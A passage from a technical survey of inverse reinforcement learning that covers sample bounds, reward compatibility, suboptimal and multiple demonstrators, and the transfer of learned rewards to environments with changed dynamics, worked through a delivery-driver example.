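In the example with a million depots, the feasible set can also exclude a reward under which the driver is only slightly suboptimal. Suppose deliveries start from every depot equally often, and the driver takes the back road from one of them. If θ = 1, the driver loses 1 on one delivery in a million, or 0.000001 on average. The feasible set excludes this reward, just as it excludes one under which the driver always chooses wrongly.

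In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues therefore proposed reward compatibility, which scores each reward by the expert's shortfall under it, the quantity in their lower bound for finite states:

J*(r) − J^E(r)

where J^E(r) is the expert's average total reward from the usual starting point, and J*(r) is that of the best policy. A low score means that the reward explains the expert well.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (Compatibility for IRL), estimates the two terms from separate data. It first runs reward-free exploration, which lets it estimate J*(r) for any reward. Given a candidate reward, it estimates J^E(r) by averaging the total reward the expert would have earned in each recorded episode. It accepts the candidate if the estimate of J*(r) minus the estimate of J^E(r) is below a threshold.

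The second step is where the dependence on S disappears. The learner doesn't need to know what the expert does in each state, only how much the expert earns on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 8H² log(4M/δ)/ε² expert episodes are enough to estimate this for M candidate rewards to within ε/2. For 1,000 rewards, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.3 million episodes, whatever the number of states. (The 2025 paper has 2 in place of 8, which would be correct if total rewards ranged over H instead of 2H.)

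The table gives the orders of the upper bounds on both kinds of data, without logarithmic factors in the other quantities.

| Problem | Expert episodes | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, all rewards | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Finite states, rewards linear in d features | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
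| Finite states, short list of M rewards | H² log(M/δ)/ε² | H³SAM log(M/δ)/ε² |

With d = 10, H = 12, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for exploration in a linear MDP gives about 3.2 billion episodes. The finite-state formula gives fewer for up to 66 states, but about 7 × 10¹⁷ for a million states. Lazzati and colleagues have no matching lower bound for linear MDPs, though they conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable.

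The last row includes a factor of M because CATY-IRL explores separately for each reward on a short list. A generative model makes this separate exploration unnecessary.

The recipe works for any class of problems that has an efficient algorithm for exploring without a reward and in which the expert's average return is easy to estimate. For fixed datasets and finite states, Lazzati and colleagues gave a bound in 2025 of order

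H⁴ log(1/δ) (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² d_min)

where d_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state and action at a given step. This bound is for the best-case and worst-case scores described earlier. They left linear MDPs with fixed datasets to future work.

### What classification gives up

CATY-IRL is a classifier that gives a yes-or-no result for one reward at a time, so someone has to propose the rewards. Lazzati and colleagues point out that no program could list the feasible set anyway, because it is infinite. But an estimated feasible set also comes with a formula for generating its members, which a classifier lacks.

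If every score is accurate to within ε, the algorithm may also misclassify rewards whose true score is within ε of the threshold. A threshold of ε accepts every feasible reward, along with some infeasible ones whose true scores are at most 2ε. A stricter threshold accepts fewer infeasible rewards but may reject feasible ones.

A low score also doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on the reward will do well under the true reward. In an example from the 2024 paper, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Her true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate reward that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup has a score of only 0.01, because the muffin is nearly the best choice under it. But an agent trained on this candidate picks the soup and loses 2 under the true reward, the largest loss possible. A second candidate, which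 swaps the values of the cake and the soup, has the same score, but an agent trained on it picks the cake and loses only 0.01. The expert's demonstrations can't distinguish the two candidates because they only show her choosing the muffin.

The feasible set has a similar weakness when a reward makes several actions equally good, as the zero reward does. With classification, the problem also arises for rewards that make the expert slightly worse than the best policy, even if no actions are equally good.

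The score is also an average over the states reached from the usual starting point, so it offers little protection under a visitation shift. In the example with a million depots, the reward θ = 1 has a score of 0.000001 if all depots are equally common. If the firm later sends all its deliveries from the one depot where the driver takes the back road, the driver's shortfall under the same reward is 1. The feasible set would have excluded this reward, but the learner would have had to query every depot to find that set.

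### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

Reward compatibility can also allow for an imperfect expert. If the expert's true shortfall lies between known limits L and U, CATY-IRL scores each reward by how far the expert's shortfall under that reward falls outside the range. The bounds in the table stay the same. But if L is zero, allowing for imperfection only enlarges the set of rewards that fit, which makes the true reward harder to identify.

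An imperfect demonstrator is more useful alongside an optimal one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies discounted problems with one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones. For each suboptimal expert, the learner knows an upper bound ξ on how much less value that expert achieves than the optimal one from any state.

In the delivery example, suppose that a trainee always takes the back road, and we know that this costs at most 0.1. The feasible rewards must then satisfy

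0 ≤ x − y + 0.3 (g − b) ≤ 0.1

where the first inequality comes from the driver and the second from the trainee. The driver's true reward just passes, with a margin of 0.1. The reward of the driver who simply enjoys motorways has a margin of 1 and is no longer feasible. Neither is the rival reward without the toll, which has a margin of 0.3 and led to the wrong road after the roadworks.

Even with the trainee, other rewards still pass, including the zero reward and a reward of 0.1 for the motorway and 0 for everything else. An agent trained on the motorway reward would still take the motorway after the roadworks and lose 0.1 per delivery.

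In the explicit formula, the new constraints limit the penalties ζ. A demonstrator's loss is the sum of the penalties for the actions it takes, weighted by how often it takes them, and this sum can't exceed ξ. A demonstrator that acts exactly like the expert incurs no penalties, so it adds no information, and one that rarely departs from the expert adds little. For example, if the trainee takes the back road on one trip in a hundred, the penalty for the back road can be as large as 100ξ.

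These constraints require more samples because the learner must estimate how often the demonstrators take each action, not just whether they ever do. If the trainee takes the back road with probability q = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the penalty can be at most ξ/q = 0.5. A learner that estimates q as 0.125 will set the limit at 0.4 and exclude some feasible rewards.

In general, an error of η in q changes the limit by about ξη/q², and estimating a small q to within η takes about q/η² samples. Keeping the change below ε therefore takes about

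(ξ/q)² / (qε²)

samples in each state. The paper proves a lower bound with this form. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which any of the additional demonstrators takes one of its actions, and let ξ be the largest of the known limits. If ξ is below π_min, there are problems on which any algorithm needs on the order of

(ξ/π_min)² S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²)

queries to learn the feasible set to within a Hausdorff distance of ε. A separate lower bound of order

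SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ((1−γ)² ε²)

comes from the optimal expert alone. This is the discounted counterpart of the 2023 lower bound for transitions that don't depend on the step. The learner needs at least the larger of the two numbers.

For the upper bound, the paper adapts US-IRL so that each query returns an action from every demonstrator. The bound for the new version is the larger of

q₁² S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²) and q₂² SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ((1−γ)² ε²)

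where q₁ is the smaller of ξ/π_min and 1/(1−γ), and q₂ is the larger of q₁ and 1. If ξ is below π_min, then q₂ = 1 and the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms. For larger ξ, the second expression can exceed its lower bound by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ)², and it is an open question which of the two can be improved. The learner also has to know π_min in advance to work out how many queries it needs.

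The increase in samples is often small by this measure. With S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formulas without constants imply that the first lower bound can exceed the second only if π_min is below about one in 1,700. But a query counts as one sample however many demonstrators answer it, so with five additional demonstrators, every query requires six people to say what they would do.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

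Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how far it falls short of optimal, and the joint feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which rules out the zero reward but not a constant one. The theory assumes that the declared limits are high enough that no reward in the set the learner is looking for violates them.

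The set never grows as demonstrators join, and Kim and colleagues give a simple condition that guarantees it shrinks. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that the existing demonstrators visit, and let α be the share of the newcomer's visits that fall outside these pairs, with later visits discounted. The set shrinks if the newcomer's declared limit is below α/Z.

To see why, take the reward that gives 1/Z to every pair visited so far and 0 to all others. The existing demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, since they never leave the rewarded pairs. The newcomer falls short by α/Z, so any limit on its shortfall below α/Z excludes this reward. The condition is demanding. If the existing demonstrators cover 2,000 pairs and half of the newcomer's visits are elsewhere, the limit has to be below 0.00025. The set may shrink even when the condition fails, and the paper also gives an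 exact criterion.

Two further theorems concern the optimal policy that nobody demonstrates. They bound its largest shortfall under any reward in the joint set:

- If a mixture of demonstrators visits state-action pairs almost as often as the optimal policy does, the shortfall is at most the L1 distance between the two sets of frequencies plus the mixture's average declared limit.
- The shortfall can also be at most some small number τ when every demonstrator is far from optimal, provided that for each reward with a larger shortfall, some demonstrator's limit excludes it.

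The second theorem requires the declared limits to be nearly exact. For each bad reward, there must be a reward that makes the optimal policy optimal and under which some demonstrator's shortfall is within τ of its limit. Moving from this reward to the bad one must raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's, so that the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds its limit under the bad reward. Nobody can check this condition from the data, because it depends on the visits of the optimal policy, which the data doesn't include.

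Neither theorem gives a number of samples. Both treat the demonstrators' visit frequencies as known, and the paper refers to earlier bounds for estimating them. The two theorems therefore bound only the identification error, and the estimation error would add to it.

In experiments on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and contributed 100 trajectories. Kim and colleagues chose a single reward by maximising the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the chosen reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted a reward to the demonstrators' shared detours.

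They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent with only one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

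## Why more samples cannot guarantee transfer to new dynamics

Extra demonstrators can narrow the set of rewards that explain the data. But if they all act under the same dynamics, some differences between rewards never show in their behaviour, so no number of samples from the source environment can reveal them. These differences can matter when someone uses the learned reward under other dynamics.

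### The part of the guarantee that carries over

The earlier bound on policy loss does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any target environment. If two rewards r and r̂ differ by at most ε at every state, action and step, an agent trained on r̂ loses at most 2H′ε under r, where H′ is the target's horizon. (If the target has more steps than the source, the reward must also be defined for the extra steps, which is a problem for rewards that depend on the step.)

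Changing the states in which episodes begin does not cause transfer to fail either. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two rewards have the same optimal policies, they still have the same optimal policies after such a change.

However, the bound on the loss applies only if r̂ is close to the expert's own reward r. The bounds for the feasible set only guarantee that r̂ is close to some truly feasible reward r̃. Write J′(π; r) for the average total of policy π in the target under r, and let D(π) = J′(π; r) − J′(π; r̃) be the difference between the totals that π collects under r and r̃. If π* is optimal in the target for r and π̂ for r̂, the agent's loss under r is exactly

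[J′(π*; r̃) − J′(π̂; r̃)] + [D(π*) − D(π̂)]

The first bracket is at most 2H′ε because r̂ is close to r̃, and more samples reduce this bound. The second bracket contains the identification error, since it is the difference between two rewards that both explain the expert perfectly. It is zero if the total difference between r and r̃ is the same for every policy in the target, but nothing in the source data ensures this.

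### Two explanations of one choice

A two-step example shows how large the second part can be. In the source, action a leads to state x and action b leads to state y, and every action at the second step ends the episode. The expert plays a, which could be explained by a reward of 1 for x or a reward of 1 for action a. Under either reward, a earns a total of 1 and b earns 0.

Observing an entropy-regularised expert would not let us tell the two rewards apart either, because under both rewards it would choose between a and b with the same probabilities and take all actions equally often at the second step.

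Now let the target send b to x with probability q and a to x with probability 1 − q, with y as the only other outcome. If the expert really wants to reach x, then a is worth 1 − q and b is worth q. An agent trained on the second reward always takes a, so it loses

max(0, 2q − 1)

This is 0 when q = 0.4, 0.2 when q = 0.6 and 1 when q = 1. For q = 0.6, the first bracket in the formula above is −1, because the second reward strongly favours a, and the second bracket is 1.2. The loss does not depend on the number of samples.

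The opposite mistake can cause a larger loss. If the expert likes action a for its own sake but the agent learned that x is worth 1, the agent switches to b as soon as q exceeds 0.5, and its loss jumps from 0 to 1.

### Rewards that differ only by redistribution

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects all the usual models of the expert: optimal, entropy-regularised, and Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its optimal Q-value. Their rewards R(s, a, s′) may also depend on the next state.

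Two such rewards differ by S′-redistribution if they have the same average over next states for every state and action:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

Suppose the delivery driver earns 1 for a motorway trip that ends on time and 0 for one that ends late. If the chance of being on time is 0.8, the average reward is 0.8. A second reward, which gives 0.75 for arriving on time and 1 for arriving late, has the same average, so every policy has the same expected total under both. After the roadworks, the chance of being on time falls to 0.6, and the average becomes 0.6 under the first reward and 0.85 under the second. The back road is worth 0.7 under both. An agent trained on the second reward therefore stays on the motorway and, measured by the first reward, gets 0.1 less than it would on the back road.

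The 2023 theorem states that if S′-redistribution does not affect the expert's behaviour, a learner cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies after the transition probabilities change, even at a single state and action. All three expert models satisfy this condition because they depend on the reward only through its averages over next states.

If rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution on its own changes nothing. But Skalse and Abate point out that in combination with potential shaping it still leaves the change

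r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for any function Φ. This is the shaping term from the explicit formula for the feasible set, with Φ in place of −V, and it contains the source's transition probabilities. The two rewards in the two-step example differ by exactly such a term.

A second theorem covers the discount factor. Potential shaping moves reward from one time to another and uses γ to compensate for the delay. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. We can add γX to the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ and subtract X from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂. With the source's discount factor γ, the two changes cancel. With a different discount factor γ′, they change the value of the longer route by (γ − γ′)X. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89 and X = −6, the longer route loses 0.06 in value, so an agent that preferred it by 0.05 now prefers the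 direct route. The theorem excludes only environments where actions have no effect on the next state, because the discount factor cannot affect which policies are optimal in them.

### How small a shift is enough

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a small change in the dynamics can prevent the learned reward's optimal policies from being similar to the right ones. They had presumed otherwise in 2023. They measured the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies in the target, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. Whatever the expert does in the source, the rewards that explain it lie up to 1 apart, however slight the change in the transition probabilities. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, with the same exception as before.

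In the delivery example, suppose the motorway's chance of an on-time arrival falls only slightly, from 0.8 in the source to 0.79 in the target. A reward of 3 for arriving on time by motorway and −8 for arriving late still averages 0.8 in the source, but it averages 0.69 in the target, so the agent takes the back road, which averages 0.7. Under the driver's true reward, the motorway is worth 0.79 in the target, so the agent loses 0.09.

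This reward lies far outside the range from −1 to 1 that the sample bounds assume. Dividing all rewards by 8 brings them into that range but leaves the rankings unchanged, so limiting the range does not restore the ranking guarantee. The division does reduce the loss to about 0.011.

The same distinction explains how two theorems that seem to conflict can both be right. Under the continuity theorem of 2023, a small error in the transition probabilities changes the feasible set only slightly. Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner who infers a reward with slightly wrong transition probabilities cannot guarantee any ranking distance below 0.5, and every estimate from finite samples is slightly wrong. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are only 0.02 apart by the measure in the continuity theorem, but they can rank policies in opposite orders.

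### What the inclusion assumption demands

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues made their bound apply to the target environment by assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. They did not work out which pairs of environments satisfy this assumption. The following derivation is not in their paper.

Take any function V of the state and form the shaping reward

u(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

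In the source, all advantages are zero under u, so every policy is optimal. The same is true of −u, which is the shaping reward for −V. Both rewards are therefore feasible whatever the expert does, and by the assumption both must be feasible in the target. The expert's policy in the target must then have the highest value in every state under both u and −u. Having the highest value under −u means having the lowest under u, so every policy must have the same value under u.

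Call this common value W(s). It satisfies the Bellman equation for every action, so

u(s, a) = W(s) − γ′ Σ p′(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

and u is a shaping reward in the target too. The shaping rewards of each environment form a linear space with S dimensions, one for each entry of V or W. Since the source's space lies inside the target's and has the same dimension, the two are equal. The assumption thus requires the source and target to share the same shaping rewards.

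The roadworks break this condition. With a value of 1 for the state "on time" and 0 elsewhere, the finite-horizon version of u gives −0.8 for the motorway, −0.5 for the back road and 1 for a punctual handover. Both roads have an expected total of 0 before the roadworks. Afterwards the motorway's total falls to −0.2 and the back road's stays at 0, so the back road is optimal under u, the motorway is optimal under −u, and no policy is optimal under both. In the two-step example, the corresponding totals are −q and q, so the assumption fails for every q above 0, although the agent that always took action a lost nothing until q passed 0.5.

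Some environments with different dynamics still have the same shaping rewards as the source. Suppose that in the target every action fails half the time, leaving the agent where it is, and otherwise works as in the source. The shaping rewards are the same in both if γ = 0.9 in the source and γ′ = 18/19 (about 0.947) in the target, because the higher discount factor makes up for the delay.

As noted earlier, the assumption also forces the expert to behave identically in both environments. The two feasible sets must then be equal, because the explicit formula shows that the shaping rewards and the expert's actions determine the whole set. Identical behaviour also means that behavioural cloning would be optimal in the target, with no need to infer a reward. The assumption therefore does not hold in the gridworlds where TRAVEL succeeded and cloning failed.

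### When a small shift does little harm

The impossibility theorems concern the worst reward in an unrestricted set. With rewards between −1 and 1, a small shift cannot make the expert's old policy much worse than the best one. Let η be the largest L1 distance between the source's and target's transition probabilities at any state, action and step. At step h, the next value is at most H − h in size, so the shift changes its average by at most (H − h)η. Over the whole episode, the value of any policy changes by at most ηH(H−1)/2. The expert's policy was optimal before the shift, so afterwards it loses at most

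H(H−1)η

under every feasible reward, including the true one. With H = 12 and η = 0.01, this is 1.32, when totals range from −12 to 12.

The two-step example attains the bound, which is 4q because η = 2q. If the rewards are −1 for a, 1 for b, 1 for x and −1 for y, both actions total 0 in the source, so a is tied for optimal. In the target, a totals −2q and b totals 2q, a difference of 4q.

The shift changes advantages by at most H(H−1)η, so an agent trained on a learned reward will keep to the expert's policy if that reward makes every other action worse by more than this. With a smaller margin, the agent can lose much of the true reward. Suppose the learned reward gives −0.99 to action a, 1 to state x and 0 to everything else, so that a's total in the source is only 0.01 higher than b's. When q = 0.01, a totals 0 and b totals 0.01, so the agent switches to b. If the expert's true reward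 is 1 for reaching x, the agent loses 0.98 after a shift of one percentage point.

Choosing a reward with a large margin prevents this, but only by making the agent copy the expert, as behavioural cloning would.

The learner doesn't need a large margin if the expert is entropy-regularised and the learner knows how random the expert's choices are, because the action frequencies then distinguish a margin of 0.01 from a margin of 1. Two rewards that produce the same frequencies differ only by a shaping term for the source. In the target, they differ by a shaping term for the target plus an error of at most 2(H − h)η at step h, since values under the two rewards differ by at most 2 for each remaining step. The loss is therefore at most 2H(H−1)η. This bound is consistent with the theorems about rankings, because the rankings can still be opposite when all the differences in value are small.

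### Restricting rewards to the state

If the reward can depend only on the state, the problem in the two-step example goes away. The reward "action a is worth 1" is ruled out, and the expert's choice of a shows that x is worth at least as much as y. Any reward that makes x strictly better leads to the right action for every q.

With more states, an optimal expert's behavior leaves more of the reward undetermined. If a third action leads to z, the expert still takes a, which shows that x is the best outcome but not whether y or z is second best. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for x, y and z are consistent with this choice, and so are 1, 0 and 0.9. If x becomes unreachable in the target environment, an agent trained on the wrong rewards chooses the worse of y and z and loses 0.9.

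The action frequencies of an entropy-regularised expert contain more information. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that two state-only rewards r and r′ explain the same frequencies only if some function f satisfies

r′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) f(s′) − f(s)

for every state and action. The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for all actions in each state. If only constant functions have this property, r′ and r differ by a constant, and the learned reward has the right optimal policies under any dynamics. The van problem satisfies this condition. Servicing a sound van changes the chance of a sound van the next day by 0.3, so f must have the same value for sound and worn vans.

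Zhang and colleagues state a different condition. The transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions, minus the identity matrix, must have rank S − 1. They use random matrix theory to argue that large random environments almost always meet this condition. As stated, it is not sufficient. If all actions have the same effect and every state can eventually reach every other, the rank is S − 1, but the expert's choices reveal nothing about a state-only reward.

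The restriction to state-only rewards also requires that the expert's own reward depend only on the state. The delivery driver dislikes tolls, which depend on the road taken rather than where it leads. A state-only reward cannot account for tolls, and the rival reward that led to the wrong road after the roadworks left them out too. The 2023 counterexamples also showed that estimates of the set of state-only rewards can stay far from the true set even when the estimated transition probabilities are almost exact.

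### Choosing a central reward

When several rewards remain, someone must choose one. In their 2025 work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing a central member of the set. A simple argument for this choice is that a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average total over the set equals its total under the average reward. An agent trained on the average reward therefore does best on average over the set.

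In the two-step example, suppose a reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of a, b, x and y, and all feasible rewards are equally likely. The average reward is then about 0.23 for a and x and −0.23 for b and y, so the action and its destination get equal credit. In the target, the expected total under this average reward is higher for a than for b by 0.93(1 − q), so the agent takes a for every q below 1.

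If the expert only wants to reach x, this agent loses 0.2 at q = 0.6, the same as an agent trained on "action a is worth 1". Using the centroid avoids the zero reward and is clearly justified on average, but it does not guarantee a low loss under a particular true reward.

The answer also depends on which rewards the average includes. Averaging only the state-only rewards gives 1/3 for x and −1/3 for y, and the agent switches to b at q = 0.5, which is right for an expert who wants to reach x. More samples from the source would make either average more accurate, but could not determine which one to use.

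## Sample bounds for rewards that must work under new dynamics, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers proved sample bounds for rewards that must work under dynamics different from those of the source environment. Some results bound only the estimation error in the new environment. Others also remove the identification error by assuming that the expert is entropy-regularised and that the learner observes it under more than one set of dynamics.

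### How well the source data cover the target

Zhao and colleagues extended their offline and online bounds to a target environment with the same states, actions and horizon as the source environment but different transition probabilities. The learner samples only the source environment, so the bounds depend on how often the source data contain the states and actions that matter in the target.

A policy π′ in the target and a behaviour policy π in the source are C-weakly transferable if, at every step, the probability that π′ visits each state-action pair in the target is at most C times the probability that π visits it in the source. The policy π′ is C-transferable if C is the smallest such bound that any source policy can achieve. Weak transferability suits a fixed dataset, where π is already chosen, while transferability suits a learner that can choose π itself.

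Suppose we want to evaluate the policy of staying on the motorway during the roadworks. If the source data contain only motorway trips, late arrivals make up 20 per cent of trips in the source but 40 per cent in the target, so the weak coefficient is 2. It is also 2 if half the source trips use the back road, because motorway trips are then half as common as in the target. The best source policy takes the motorway on five trips out of seven and gives a coefficient of 1.4. If the roadworks sent drivers to a state that no source policy can reach, both coefficients would be infinite.

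For small ε, the bounds are of the following order, where log N again measures the variety of rewards to be covered:

| Source data | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | H⁴SA C log N / ε², with C the weak coefficient |
| Episodes that the learner plays itself | HSA C (C + H³ log N) / ε², with C the transferability coefficient |

The factor A in the first row comes from adding up the ratios over all SA state-action pairs. A deterministic target policy takes only one action in each state, so the same proof gives the bound without A. The second row holds simultaneously for all target policies with a coefficient of at most C. If C is below H³ log N, the bound is C times the source bound and requires the same extremely small ε.

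If the data cover an optimal policy of the target environment in this sense, an agent trained there on RLP's estimated reward loses at most ε under the true reward, because the estimate is never too high.

This guarantee compares the true and estimated reward mappings when both use the same values V and penalties ζ. In the delivery example, the driver's true reward has V equal to 0.8 at the depot, 1 when on time and 0 when late, with a penalty of 0.1 for the back road. The rival reward without the toll has the same V and a penalty of 0.3. With enough data, the estimate built with 0.1 is close to the true reward, and the estimate built with 0.3 is close to the rival. The coefficients control only this estimation error. An exactly optimal driver's choices don't show which penalty to use, and an agent trained with 0.3 still takes the wrong road after the roadworks.

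Zhao and colleagues also consider a target environment with its own expert. For this case they adopt the inclusion assumption of 2021, and they suggest that it holds approximately when the two environments are close. The continuity theorem of 2023 supports this only as long as the expert's policy stays the same, and even a small change in the dynamics can change that policy.

### What an entropy-regularised expert reveals

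An entropy-regularised expert maximises its total reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of its action probabilities in each state it visits, multiplied by a temperature τ. The expert's policy then satisfies

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ)

where Q and V include the future bonuses. Taking logarithms shows that the advantage of each action is τ log π(a | s). In the explicit formula for the feasible set, the penalties ζ were free numbers. Here the action frequencies determine them, and the formula becomes

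r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + τ log π(a | s)

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves that these are exactly the rewards that explain the expert. V can be any function of the state, so only the shaping term is undetermined.

In the delivery example, let u = x − y be the difference in reward between the motorway and the back road, and w = g − b the difference between a punctual and a late handover. The true reward has u = −0.2 and w = 1, so the motorway is better by u + 0.3w = 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1, the driver takes the back road on 27 per cent of trips. Under the rival reward without the toll, the driver would take it on only 5 per cent, so the frequencies rule that reward out.

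They do not rule out u = 0.1 and w = 0, the reward of a driver who mildly prefers motorways and doesn't care about punctuality. This reward also gives a margin of 0.1, but after the roadworks it favours the motorway by 0.1, while the true reward favours the back road by 0.1.

### How a second environment removes the ambiguity

Suppose we also observe the driver during the roadworks. The motorway is now worse by 0.1, so the driver takes it on only 27 per cent of trips. This gives two equations:

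u + 0.3w = 0.1 and u + 0.1w = −0.1

Their only solution is u = −0.2 and w = 1, which is the true reward apart from constants that don't affect behaviour. It predicts the driver's choices whatever the chance of arriving on time by either road.

Each environment generally leaves its own shaping rewards undetermined, so two environments together leave only the shaping rewards they share, which always include constant rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Rolland and colleagues (2022) with a test for whether they share any others. Each environment has a matrix, with SA rows and S columns, that turns V into a shaping reward. The environments share only constant rewards if and only if the two matrices, placed side by side, have rank 2S − 1. In that case, two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward identify it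 up to a constant, and the recovered reward has the right optimal policies under any dynamics.

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the error in w also depends on how different the environments are. If the learner sees 1,000 trips before the roadworks and 1,000 during them, the typical error is about 0.05. If the roadworks had cut the motorway's chance of punctuality only from 0.8 to 0.79, the equations would still have a single solution, but the typical error would be about 1, as large as w itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 times as many trips.

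The 2024 paper gives an example in which this leads to a completely wrong reward. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the expert receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1. Actions have no effect in one source environment, while in the other, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. With β = 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the expert takes this action 49.8 per cent of the time in state 0. An expert that wanted to avoid state 1 would take it 50.2 per cent of the time. Telling these two rates apart with 95 per cent confidence takes about 130,000 observations in state 0.

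A learner with less data may well choose the opposite reward, under which both experts are almost optimal. In a new environment, state 1 might be permanent, and the agent might be able to choose whether to leave state 0. An agent trained on the opposite reward then mostly stays in state 0 and loses 4.81 out of about 16.2. (The paper's definition of this environment names state 1 where its numbers require state 0.)

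### Principal angles between environments

The 2024 paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the principal angles between their spaces of shaping rewards. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the pairs already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

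In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees when β = 0.01 and about 36 degrees when β = 0.75, the largest possible β in that example.

The transfer theorem relies on bounds that relate an agent's loss to the distance between two rewards, measured after removing the best-fitting shaping term. If an agent is optimal for one reward, its loss under the other is between σ/2 and 1/(2κ) times the square of this distance. The constants σ and κ depend on the regularisation and the size of the problem, and the loss includes the entropy bonus.

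Suppose now that both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under a learned reward. The lower limit implies that, apart from shaping, the learned reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one in each source environment. If the two shaping spaces meet at a small angle, rewards can be near both and still be far from the truth. Trigonometry limits the remaining distance to √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2), now ignoring only constants. The upper limit turns this back into a loss, so under any dynamics whatsoever the agent loses at most

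ε̂ / (κσ sin²(θ₂/2))

The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 98,000 for β = 0.01 and about 11 for β = 0.75. With more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair of environments with the largest θ₂, which may leave much of the information in the other environments unused.

A single expert can also be enough if the target is close to the source. For a target whose largest principal angle to the source is θ_max, the loss is at most

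(2/κ) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max)

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the maximum but not the second, which limits the identification error. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1−γ) × √(S/A) times the size of the change in the transition matrix, so a small change in the dynamics causes only a small loss, which is compatible with the impossibility theorems about rankings.

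### An algorithm with a PAC guarantee, and its constants

The same paper gives an algorithm for finding a reward under which K experts are all nearly optimal. It repeats three steps:

- In each source environment, train an agent on the current reward.
- Compare how often the agent and the expert visit each state and action.
- Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the agent, and lower it where the agent goes more often.

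The algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all rounds. With on the order of K log(SA/δ)/ε̂² demonstrations from each expert and on the order of K²/ε̂² rounds, every expert is within ε̂ of optimal under this average reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample bound includes only demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the learner can train an agent in each source environment, which requires samples from that environment or a simulator of it.

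Together with the transfer theorem, this gives a complete guarantee, but the constants are enormous. For the usual entropy, the factor between ε̂ and the transfer loss contains exp(2R/((1−γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward. With S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the factor is about 6.5 × 10²¹, even if the two environments are as different as possible and every policy visits all states equally often. Guaranteeing a transfer loss of at most 0.1 would then take on the order of 10⁴⁶ demonstrations from each expert. With Tsallis entropy, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³. The bound is only a sufficient condition, and the paper leaves open how much it could be reduced with better proofs.

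In experiments, two experts crossed a gridworld with wind from different directions, and the learner used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger wind, which increased θ₂, and more demonstrations both improved transfer to a grid with wind from a third direction and to one where the actions had swapped effects. These results match the trends in the theorem but do not test its constants.

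### Faster rates within one environment

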